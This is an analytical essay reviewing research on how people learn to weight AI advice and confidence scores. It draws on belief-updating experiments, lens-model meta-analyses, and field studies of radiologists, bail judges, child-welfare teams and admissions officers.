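Group averages suggest that people learn gradually, but an average can rise gradually even if some people change their minds completely and others never do. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured beliefs often enough to check how individuals learn. Their 240 participants used an AI for three tasks in random order: grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks. In each of ten trials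 per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

The study description doesn't mention showing people confidence scores, so the results concern what Li and Steyvers would call baseline trust. On average, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. People also carried beliefs from one task to the next. For every 10 points more they trusted the AI at the end of one task, they trusted it 3 to 4 points more at the start of another, even though the AI's accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated.

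The same researchers reanalysed the 7,200 trials in *The Belief Update Gate*. Participants reported exactly the same belief as before on 67.3% of trials. When they changed it, the change averaged about 95% of what Bayes' rule required. The apparent half-speed learning was a mixture of no change and nearly full-sized changes.

The 95% figure leaves out every trial on which someone should have changed their belief but didn't, and larger surprises were more likely to produce a change. The figure therefore doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention.

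A person's belief can also change without changing the number they report. If someone believes the AI is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen ten earlier cases, one more right answer should raise that belief to only about 73%. A person who rounds to the nearest ten would still answer 70%.

However, rounding can't explain the people who never changed their report in all 30 trials of a task. Their estimates started and ended about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy, while other participants started equally far off and ended 21 points away. The people who never changed saw outcomes just as surprising as everyone else did, and AI literacy didn't predict who they would be.

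In the other experiments, when a group is on average halfway to the right belief about an AI's scores, everyone may be learning slowly, or some people may have stopped revising their beliefs. More practice may help slow learners but do little for people who have stopped. Researchers need to report individual learning curves to distinguish these cases. Li and Steyvers partly did this by separating non-learners in the reversed group.

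### When users also have their own evidence

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers gave each of 110 participants one of five AIs that differed in accuracy and discrimination. Participants had useful impressions of their own and received feedback on each of 100 trials.

To judge how well each group used the scores, we can compare its final accuracy with the accuracy that the paper's formula gives for an ideal user. The version used here assumes that the user knows exactly how accurate the AI is at each score but is equally sure of all their own answers. The last column shows the formula's result for each group, calculated from the group's unaided accuracy.

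| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Ideal use of the AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People came within 4 points of the formula with every AI, even though the averages include the early trials, when they were still learning. Better discrimination helped them even though the AI's accuracy stayed at 66%. In the best case, they were 12 points more accurate than the AI alone and 25 points more accurate than they had been without it.

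The least accurate AI was as useful as any other. If its confidence scores had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, a participant could have accepted the 55 right answers in every 100 and relied on their own judgment for the other 45. Getting 57% of those right would have brought the total to about 81 correct answers in every 100.

The formula underestimates the best possible performance because it ignores how sure people are of each answer, which they can also use. With the useless score, participants slightly beat the formula, perhaps by keeping their own answer when they felt sure. The Bayesian model in Zonca and colleagues' advisor experiment included these differences in certainty, which may be one reason their participants fell further short of it. Each AI here had only 21 to 23 users, so gaps of a few points are uncertain.

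The published averages don't show whether participants learned what the scores meant from the outcomes or did well from the start by taking the scores roughly at face value. A learning curve would distinguish these possibilities.

A small exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found that people followed an AI less when they were more certain of their own answer. When their first answer differed from the AI's, the 27 people in the analysis switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they had rated their confidence at 1 out of 5, but only 36% of the time if they had rated it at 5. Switching less when confident is sensible, but how often people should switch depends on how accurate both they and the AI are at each level of confidence.

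The age-guessing experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* suggests that people don't combine their own estimates with an AI's verdict by the usual rules of probability. Its 377 participants estimated the probability that a person was over 21 and could revise it after seeing the AI's verdict, which came without a confidence score. If the AI is right 80% of the time for both age groups, a verdict of "over 21" should move someone from 50% to 80% under Bayes' rule, but someone who started at 5% should move only to 17%.

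Participants showed the opposite pattern. Their beliefs changed most when the AI contradicted something they were nearly sure of, and less when they were undecided. If they thought there was at least about a 62% chance that the person was over 21, they became hardly more certain when the AI agreed. Giving half of them details of the AI's accuracy didn't change this pattern.

These results look more like averaging than adding up evidence, and displaying the AI's confidence could make averaging more harmful. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, a user is 80% sure of one, and an AI gives the same answer with 70% confidence. If both are calibrated and their evidence is independent, the user should become about 90% sure. A user who averages the two numbers would drop to 75%, treating the AI's agreement as a reason for doubt. The age experiment couldn't reveal this mistake because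 its AI didn't display a confidence level.

Researchers could test for it by combining the two experiments by Li and Steyvers. Participants with useful evidence of their own would use each of the four AIs from *Learning to Trust* and report a probability before and after seeing its score. Their reports would show whether they learned what the score meant and how they combined it with their own evidence. Some trials would need to omit the AI, to account for the lasting drift in self-confidence that *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes.

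## Meta-analyses and observation of real work

Experiments on learning from AI scores are still few and short. Two other kinds of evidence cover more people and longer periods: meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and records of professionals who have worked with an algorithm's output for months or years.

### Five decades of lens-model studies

In a 2007 working paper, Karelaia and Hogarth combined lens-model results from 78 papers. These covered almost 320,000 judgments in 259 environments, each with its own cues, criterion and conditions. The version they published in 2008 covers 249 environments from 86 papers, so its figures may differ slightly from those below.

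People's achievement averaged 0.55, compared with 0.79 for the best linear use of the cues. Matching (G) averaged 0.81 and consistency (Rs) 0.80. Replacing each person with a linear model of their own judgments would have raised achievement to about 0.64.

Median matching was 0.91, well above the mean, because people matched most environments well and a minority very badly. Someone with median matching and median consistency (0.83) loses 9% of the achievable correlation to wrong weights and 17% to inconsistency. Across environments, however, achievement correlated more strongly with matching (0.77) than with consistency (0.52). People usually seem to lose more to inconsistency, but many of the worst results come from wrong weights.

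Matching averaged 0.88 in environments with two or three cues and 0.71 in those with more, while consistency didn't depend on the number of cues. Radiologists and loan officers usually have more than three cues besides the AI score, so laboratory tasks with two or three cues probably overstate how well they will weight that score.

Achievement was about the same in the laboratory (0.56) as in field studies of judgments in natural settings (0.52). Matching was lower in the field (0.74 compared with 0.83), but every field study had more than three cues, compared with 24% of laboratory studies. Among environments with more than three cues, the difference in matching was no longer significant, and people were more consistent in the field than in the laboratory (0.84 compared with 0.78).

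In the field studies, people were also more consistent when the environment was more predictable. Karelaia and Hogarth found no such relation in the laboratory studies, so Dudycha and Naylor's 1966 finding that consistency stayed close to predictability may not be typical of laboratory tasks.

Experts had lower matching than novices, but their tasks were less predictable. After allowing for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but had no better matching or achievement. Experts also seem to have used information missing from the regressions, since C averaged 0.17 for them and 0.03 for novices. This is probably why replacing an expert with a linear model would have raised achievement by only about 0.01, compared with 0.11 for a novice.

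When people could learn over several blocks of trials, their achievement rose by an average of 0.18 over about 100 trials. The next table shows the gains by type of feedback. Some environments used more than one type.

| Feedback | Environments | Achievement at the start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Outcomes | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| The person's own cue weights | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
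| Information about the task | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

All four groups finished between 0.52 and 0.59, so the largest gains partly reflect low starting points. After adjusting for these, Karelaia and Hogarth found that only information about the task, such as the cues' true weights, reliably helped. It raised G × Rs by about 0.1 but had no significant effect on the gain in achievement.

They found no evidence that outcome feedback improved learning. This can't be true of every task, because people can't learn whether a cue whose name means nothing to them predicts higher or lower outcomes without seeing outcomes or getting some other information. The comparison is also weak, because only ten environments lacked feedback. But the result supports telling staff how often the AI is right at each confidence score.

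### Why a second meta-analysis found lower achievement

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) combined 31 studies covering 49 tasks. The studies included 1,055 judges; the paper's total of 1,151 counts some people more than once. The table compares its averages with Karelaia and Hogarth's.

| | Karelaia and Hogarth, all | Karelaia and Hogarth, no opportunity to learn | Kaufmann and colleagues, uncorrected | Kaufmann and colleagues, corrected |
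|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching (G) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Predictability (Re) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Linear model of the judge | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The two meta-analyses disagree mainly because they cover different studies. Kaufmann and colleagues left out studies in which people received feedback or could learn during the task, reasoning that managers and physicians often never find out whether they were right. About three-quarters of Karelaia and Hogarth's environments gave people an opportunity to learn. Without those environments, their average achievement falls from 0.55 to 0.44, much closer to Kaufmann and colleagues' 0.39. Kaufmann and colleagues also gave more weight to tasks with more judges, whereas Karelaia and Hogarth weighted every environment equally.

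The corrections, by contrast, raise the correlations. Measurement error weakens correlations, so Kaufmann and colleagues estimated what they would have been without it. Suppose physicians' judgments correlate 0.40 with a criterion measured without error, and their repeated judgments of the same cases correlate 0.73, the value the researchers used for medical studies that reported none. The corrected achievement is 0.40/√0.73, or 0.47.

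Correcting for errors in recording the criterion makes sense, because a faulty test is not the physician's fault. Correcting for the physician's own unreliability is less clearly justified, since a patient receives one judgment, including any error in it. The uncorrected figures seem more useful for predicting how well people will do with an AI score at work.

The correction also weakens the case for replacing people with models. Kaufmann and colleagues report an advantage of 0.23 for linear models, but they subtract people's uncorrected achievement (0.39) from the models' corrected figure (0.62). Using corrected figures for both reduces the advantage to 0.17.

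Achievement by field ranged from 0.22 in psychology to 0.50 in business. Experts did slightly worse than students before correction (0.37 and 0.40) and about equally well after it (0.47 and 0.46). This supports Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that experience alone doesn't raise achievement.

### Sampling situations as well as people

Brunswik argued that studying the environment as carefully as the person meant sampling situations as well as people. We learn little about everyday judgment from a study of 500 randomly chosen adults if all of them judge the same few artificial cases. He proposed "representative design", in which an experiment includes situations as they occur, with their natural frequencies and correlations.

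To test an AI score this way, a researcher would take a random sample of a bank's real applications and show loan officers the AI's score for each. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a similar study by Einhorn, in which physicians judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from patients' biopsy slides. Einhorn compared their judgments with how long the patients survived. But real cues overlap, which makes it hard to estimate the weight of each.

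Karelaia and Hogarth concede that most of the environments they analyzed do not meet Brunswik's standard. For example, 62% of the laboratory studies used uncorrelated cues, while none of the field studies did.

A hospital study shows how much a typical cue-learning task differs from AI-assisted work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analysed 117,063 scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. From 2019, the hospitals introduced an AI that flags scans where it detects a clot.

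Most radiologists in the study had fewer relevant cases than laboratory participants, which makes learning harder. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, or roughly 36 per radiologist over as many as five years. The busiest quarter of radiologists read a median of 982 scans each, which implies about 105 flags. The least busy quarter read a median of 7 scans and may never have seen a flag. A loan officer who handles ten applications a day, by contrast, would see 100 cases in two weeks.

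**Delayed and missing outcomes** make learning harder. Only 3.8% of patients in the embolism study had a follow-up scan within 30 days, so radiologists rarely had a later scan to check their reading against. Delay can also make it unclear which decision caused an outcome. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval strategy game with two AI advisors. The final result came after as many as seven decisions. Players often misidentified the decisions that had caused a loss and tended to blame one of the advisors. No group received immediate feedback on each decision, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the confusion came from the delay.

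**Consequences of errors.** High stakes could help people learn by making them pay closer attention, but they seem more likely to make learning harder, because they reduce the number of informative outcomes. More than 30% of patients with an untreated embolism die, compared with less than 10% of treated patients, so a radiologist may accept a doubtful flag to be safe. If the patient then recovers, the radiologist may never discover that there was no clot. Karelaia and Hogarth also warn that lens-model statistics treat errors in both directions as equally serious, which may not suit work like this.

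Experts judge more consistently, which should help them give an AI's confidence score a steady weight. But in some of Karelaia and Hogarth's analyses, people who started with more expertise gained less from learning, so experts may be slower to change that weight.

**Changing cases.** The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75% after the AI was introduced. Most laboratory tasks keep the mix of cases constant. Changes in the mix make learning harder because old outcomes become a poorer guide to new cases. *Is a score enough?*, which discusses AI severity scores in radiology, points out that the AI may change too, leaving radiologists with an outdated understanding of its scores.

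**Correlated cues** can make prediction easier but make it harder to learn what each cue adds, as in the redundancy experiments. With highly correlated cues, G × Rs averaged 0.83 in Karelaia and Hogarth's environments that allowed learning and 0.46 in those that didn't. With uncorrelated cues, the two averages were almost equal (0.73 and 0.72). However, only 25 environments had highly correlated cues, and matching was worse overall when cues were more correlated. A radiologist could therefore become good at diagnosing with an AI without learning how much its output adds to the scan.

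### Radiologists became less likely to reject the AI

The radiologists in the embolism study rejected nearly 30% of the AI's positive flags in the first year of use. By the second year they were rejecting about 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly level. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three explanations for the fall. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right. They may instead have become less critical of the flags, which researchers call automation bias. Or they may have wanted to avoid blame for missing a clot that the AI had found. The three would look the same in these figures, which measure agreement rather than accuracy.

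The flags may also have changed. If the AI flagged the same scans as before and radiologists accepted 18 percentage points more of the flags, the share of all scans with a diagnosed embolism should have risen by nearly 2 points. The study found no discernible change in that share, but the share varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, so a rise of that size could have gone undetected. Staff turnover and the later introduction of the AI at some hospitals could also have contributed.

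Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also found large differences between radiologists. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost no flags, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. The rejection rate at the 95th percentile had fallen from about 65% to 30% by the second year before rising again. They suggest that some radiologists deferred too much at first and later became more independent.

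Chance could explain part of this spread if each radiologist sees few flags. If every radiologist had the same 12% chance of rejecting a flag and saw five flags in a year, about half would reject none and one in nine would reject at least two. The radiologist at the 95th percentile can also be a different person each year, so the rise in that percentile doesn't show that any individual became more critical.

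The same acceptance rate can result from different ways of working. Radiologists who rarely examined the AI's alerts and those who examined them most often agreed with about 81% of positive flags, while those in between agreed with 91%. Those who rarely examined the alerts may have been ignoring the AI, and those who examined them most often may have been checking it carefully. Years since medical school showed no clear relation to agreement, so general experience doesn't seem to substitute for experience with the AI.

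Interviews give some support to the idea that radiologists learn. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists who used AI to read chest X-rays described learning which findings it often got wrong and rechecking those more carefully. This would be a configural relation, which people find hard to learn in the laboratory. But people's accounts of their own judgments aren't always accurate, and the radiologists may also have learned about the AI's weaknesses from colleagues.

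### Judges went back to their old habits

The radiologists in the embolism study saw only a flag, but many American judges have had risk assessments that rate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. The judges seem to have used these assessments less over time.

In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, which covers more than one million criminal cases, found that judges changed how they set bail but gradually returned to their old habits. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

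Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants with higher risk scores received longer sentences for felonies, but here too judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

This doesn't show that judges learned the scores were poor predictors. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that the judges had other aims. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that the judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. A judge can believe that a young defendant is likely to reoffend and still think that a long sentence would be wrong.

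Some judges may never have used the scores enough to learn anything. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published interviews with 23 judges and other legal officials in one state. Judges called a sentencing tool "useless" and "a waste of time", and some people didn't know their court was supposed to be using it.

### A useful score with little direct weight

Child-protection workers used a risk score in most decisions but didn't follow it mechanically. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk that a child would be removed to foster care within two years.

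The teams consulted the score in at least 73% of these decisions. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families overall and no more children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

A lens-model regression could therefore give this score a low weight and miss most of its benefit, which seems to have come from changing how workers used their other cues. But Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score, not the number shown, so the trial measures the effect of having the tool rather than the effect of seeing an 18 instead of a 12.

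Workers elsewhere have also relied on the score selectively. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County whose staff see a single risk score based on hundreds of data points. According to Lee and colleagues, staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could probably tell something was wrong because they also had the caller's account and the family's records.

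### What only random assignment can show

Suppose a college admissions officer never looks at the AI's score. An AI trained on past admissions would still tend to give high scores to the applicants the officer admits, because both respond to many of the same qualities. A regression of the officer's decisions could then give the score a substantial weight, even though the score had no influence on them. Adding the recorded cues to the regression solves this only if they include every quality that both the officer and the AI respond to.

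Lee and colleagues avoided the problem in an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two models of similar accuracy on slightly different historical data. For more than 70% of applicants, the two models' scores fell in different tenths of the scale. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. Because the choice was random, any difference in admission rates between applicants whose higher score the officers saw and those whose lower score they saw would be an effect of the score itself.

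They found little difference, even when the models disagreed substantially, so the officers apparently gave the score almost no direct weight on average. That may have been appropriate, because the university introduced the score as a rough signal for deciding which applications to read first. The experiment covered a single admissions cycle, so it provides little evidence of how weights change with experience.

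These studies suggest that people's use of an algorithm can change over several years, increasing among the radiologists and decreasing among the judges. Because nobody randomised what these people saw, we can't tell how much of either change came from learning. None of the studies followed professionals learning from a graded AI confidence score with regular feedback on outcomes.

Repeating Lee and colleagues' method with the same users every year would show whether the weight they give a score changes with experience. To tell whether the change was an improvement, researchers would also need the true outcomes, including those that normally stay unknown because of the users' own decisions. In the embolism study, for example, a panel of specialists could reread a random sample of flagged and unflagged scans without seeing the AI's result or the original diagnosis.
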